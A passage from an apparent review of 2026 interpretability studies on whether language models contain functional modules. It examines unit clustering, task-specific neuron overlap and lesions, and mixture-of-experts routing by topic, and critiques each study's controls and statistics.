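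The researchers report that the communities had significantly different skill profiles (p < 0.05) in all three models they tested. This test is circular because they had formed the communities by grouping matrices with similar profiles. They also grouped the skills by shared matrices and compared the result with four standard categories: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The agreement scores ranged from about −0.05 to 0.08, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is a perfect match.

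A more useful test was whether the communities helped with fine-tuning. The researchers chose data sets requiring skills that matched a community's profile and trained only that community's matrices. For comparison, they trained an equally large set of other matrices, all the matrices, or none.

Training a community changed its weights the most, but accuracy was not clearly better than after training the random set. Training all the matrices gave the highest accuracy. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that skills in these models are spread widely and only weakly localised.

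The comparison was strict, however, because each random set replaced a community's matrices with matrices of the same type from one or two layers away. If neighbouring layers do similar work, the random set may have shared the community's function. Fine-tuning also shows where a model can learn a skill, which may not be where it already performs the skill, and no one tested this by switching off a community.

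### Grouping units by activity

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models* (2026), Yu, Li and colleagues grouped individual feed-forward units across all layers of three Qwen2.5 models, which range from 1.5 to 7 billion weights. They used 8,400 instructions from seven categories, including coding, translation and ethics, and set aside 1,400 for testing.

For each unit, they averaged the size of its activity over all the tokens in an instruction, then rescaled these averages to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across instructions. The method divides the units and the instructions into K groups at the same time, so that each group of units has its own group of instructions. It tries to maximise

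$$\mathcal{L}=\xi\times B,\qquad B=\frac{K}{\sum_{k}\frac{1}{|U_k||S_k|}}$$

Here ξ is the average activity of units on their own group's instructions, and |U<sub>k</sub>| and |S<sub>k</sub>| are the numbers of units and instructions in group k. Without B, the search tends to produce one huge group and many tiny ones. The algorithm moves each unit to the group that raises the score most, does the same for each instruction, and repeats until no unit or instruction changes group.

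With ten groups in the largest model, ξ was 0.70, so units were on average 0.7 standard deviations more active than usual on their own instructions. The researchers compared this with five other clustering methods but not with shuffled data.

A rough calculation gives the ξ expected by chance. If the activity were pure noise and the 7,000 instructions used for the search were in ten equal groups, a unit's average over one group would have a standard deviation of 1/√700, or 0.038. The highest of its ten averages would typically be 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so assigning every unit to its best group would give a ξ of only about 0.06. The units clearly vary together, but a shared response to something as simple as the length of an instruction could also produce such groups.

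In a second test, a simple classifier predicted the category of each held-out instruction from the average activity of the ten groups. In the largest model, it was right 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the best rival clustering and 14% for guessing. The groups contain information about the category, but hardly more than those of an ordinary clustering method. The study did not compare them with random groups of units, which might also contain some of this information.

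Yu and colleagues call the modules decoupled, but their method requires every unit to belong to exactly one group. They describe this group as the unit's primary function and accept that the unit may have other functions. They did not remove any group, so the study shows which units are active together but not whether the model needs them for a particular task.

### Do different kinds of task need different units?

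Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, started with 46 tasks instead of groups of units. The tasks covered four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. Each domain corresponds to a network in the human brain, although neuroscientists have not tested many of the individual tasks on people. They studied six models with between 24 and 123 billion weights.

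Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers. "The keys on the table" should continue with "are", for example, and "The key on the table" with "is". For every feed-forward unit, the researchers calculated

$$\text{score}_i=(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}})\times\frac{\partial m}{\partial z_i}$$

where z<sub>i</sub> is the unit's activity and m is how strongly the model prefers the original answer. A high score requires both that the unit responds differently to the two prompts and that the answer is sensitive to it. For each task, the researchers kept the top 0.1% of units, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

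The overlap between two tasks is the number of units they share divided by the number of units in either task's set. It averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% between domains. A difference this large was extremely rare in 10,000 random reassignments of the tasks to domains (p < 0.0001). Clustering the tasks by their overlap roughly recovered the four domains.

Since the sets are the same size, these figures mean that two tasks share about 23% of their top units if they belong to the same domain and about 6% if they do not, compared with about 0.1% for two random sets. This looks more like a tendency for similar tasks to use some of the same units than like four separate modules, because even similar tasks have mostly different top units and tasks from different domains still share far more than chance would predict.

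The researchers also disrupted the top units for one task while the model performed a different task, by replacing those units' activity with their activity on the alternative prompt. The table gives the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| domain | own units, other tasks in the domain | own units, tasks in other domains | other domains' units, this domain's tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
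| language | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. The result for social reasoning is in the same direction but is not statistically significant by itself. The overall within-domain average of 25.9 points is weighted toward formal reasoning, because 20 of the 46 tasks are formal and they make up about two thirds of the within-domain task pairs. Weighting the four domains equally would lower the average to 19 points.

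Comparing the effects of removing different domains' units is a more demanding control than removing random units. In *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026), random removal reduced accuracy on four benchmarks to zero in a Llama model with 8 billion weights only when it approached 10% of all units. Removing a random 0.1% would probably have done little, so removing almost any important set would have done more damage. The other domains' units matter for some task, so the selective damage is more informative.

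Other checks make it less likely that the domains merely reflect shared vocabulary. GPT-2, which can do the language tasks but not the reasoning ones, mainly showed a division between language and everything else. Similarity between the prompts also recovered the four domains less well than overlap between units did. Format could still contribute, because seven of the nine physical tasks used the same template with two worked examples. If the units found from those seven tasks serve physical reasoning and not just the template, they should also affect the other two tasks.

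The size of the damage also depends on the kind of lesion. Substituting activity from the alternative prompt pushes the model towards the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead replaced each unit's activity in one model with its average, the losses within domains were 66–88% smaller. For formal reasoning, the loss was 8 points instead of 33. The damage was still selective, but the model could evidently solve most problems without the information in these units.

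The domains are also less distinct when more units are included. With the top-scoring 5% of units instead of the top 0.1%, the average overlap within domains was only 1.4 times the overlap between them. Disrupting these larger sets in one model lowered performance by 43 points within domains and 17 points between them.

This is the strongest evidence for functional modules among the studies of ordinary language models, but it does not address structural modules. The researchers did not measure how strongly units for the same domain connect to one another, and they found that units for the four domains were in many of the same layers.

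### Experts that divide by topic

In a mixture-of-experts model, the feed-forward part of each layer is already divided into many small networks, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token. In *EMO*, Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026) trained two such models with the same architecture and data. Both had 128 experts in each layer and used eight for each token.

In the standard model, the router could assign each token to any experts. In EMO, the router first selected a pool of experts for the whole document by averaging its scores over all the tokens, then assigned each token to experts from that pool. The pool's size varied at random during training so that the model would learn to work with groups of different sizes. Training used no labels for the documents' topics.

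Training also had to prevent the router from using a few experts for everything. The researchers balanced the use of experts over many more documents than usual, because the standard method of balancing it within small batches of text would push the tokens of a single document towards different experts.

Tokens from 12,000 documents were clustered into 32 groups according to which experts the router tended to select. The clusters corresponded to types of words, such as prepositions or definite articles, in the standard model and to topics, such as health or US politics, in EMO.

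The researchers tested whether the division was useful by deleting all experts except those the router favoured for a subject. With a quarter of the experts left, EMO lost about 1 percentage point of accuracy and the standard model lost about 10. With an eighth left, the losses were about 3 and 15 points. Deleting experts at random quickly reduced accuracy to chance. Small sets of experts also did poorly on a miscellaneous category of questions, as one would expect if each set covered only some topics.

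This modularity did little harm to performance. With all its experts, EMO scored 42.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 42.4% for the standard model. It did slightly worse on some other tests, such as school mathematics problems (12.0% compared with 13.9%).

The architecture separates the experts in a layer equally in both models, since they can influence one another only through the rest of the network. Yet the experts specialized by type of word in one model and by topic in the other, so the boundaries between experts in the weights are not enough to tell how a model's experts specialize.

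The deletion test mainly shows that a chosen set of experts is sufficient for a subject. To show that the set is necessary, Wang and colleagues would need to delete only the mathematics experts and check that performance fell more on mathematics than on history. They suggest that a developer could switch off unwanted abilities by deleting the corresponding experts, but other experts might be able to provide the same abilities.

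### Testing a label on new inputs

Labeling a group is easier than showing that the label is correct. Yu and colleagues gave a language model the instructions that activated each group most strongly and asked what those instructions had in common. One set of five labels included "Short, Direct Queries", non-English content and competitive programming problems.

These labels describe the inputs, and a model asked for a common feature will usually find one. The examples that activate a group most strongly can also be misleading, since a group might respond most strongly to programming problems but be active mostly on ordinary text that contains lists or symbols. The classifier described above does not test the labels, because it predicted the seven original categories and did not use the new labels.

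A simple test of the labels would be to fix them and then collect new instructions. Someone who had not seen the original examples would try to match the groups to the labels. For each group, they would see some new instructions that activated it strongly and some that did not. With five groups, the chance of guessing all five matches correctly is 1 in 120.

Success would show that the labels describe when the groups are active, but several descriptions might fit equally well. Changing one feature of the prompt at a time would help choose between them. If a group responds to non-English text, translating a question into French should activate it, whatever the question is about. If a group responds to short queries, adding irrelevant sentences should reduce its activity. A programming group should respond to a programming question written in plain prose, but not to a recipe laid out like code.

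A functional label should also let researchers predict what happens when the group is removed. Before removing a group labeled "programming", they should state which tasks will suffer, which will not, and how large the difference will be compared with removing an equally active group. These tasks should differ from the ones that suggested the label.

Some of these studies have already run such tests. Han and colleagues chose their domains in advance, and units found using one task usually affected other tasks in the same domain more than tasks in other domains. This supports the label "formal reasoning" better than a summary of active examples could. Bhandari and colleagues used skill profiles to predict which matrices would be worth fine-tuning, but the prediction failed. In EMO, experts chosen using a few questions on a subject also worked on new questions, although nobody tested the names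 of the 32 clusters in this way.

*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports thousands of groups of units in a Llama model with 8 billion weights, found without specifying their functions in advance. The groups relate to behaviours such as grammatical agreement, copying and arithmetic. On 10.3% of new prompts, groups of at most 128 units were both necessary and sufficient in at least one layer, by the paper's criteria. On the other 89.7%, the model may have relied on larger groups, on several layers together, or on functions that cannot be separated by unit.
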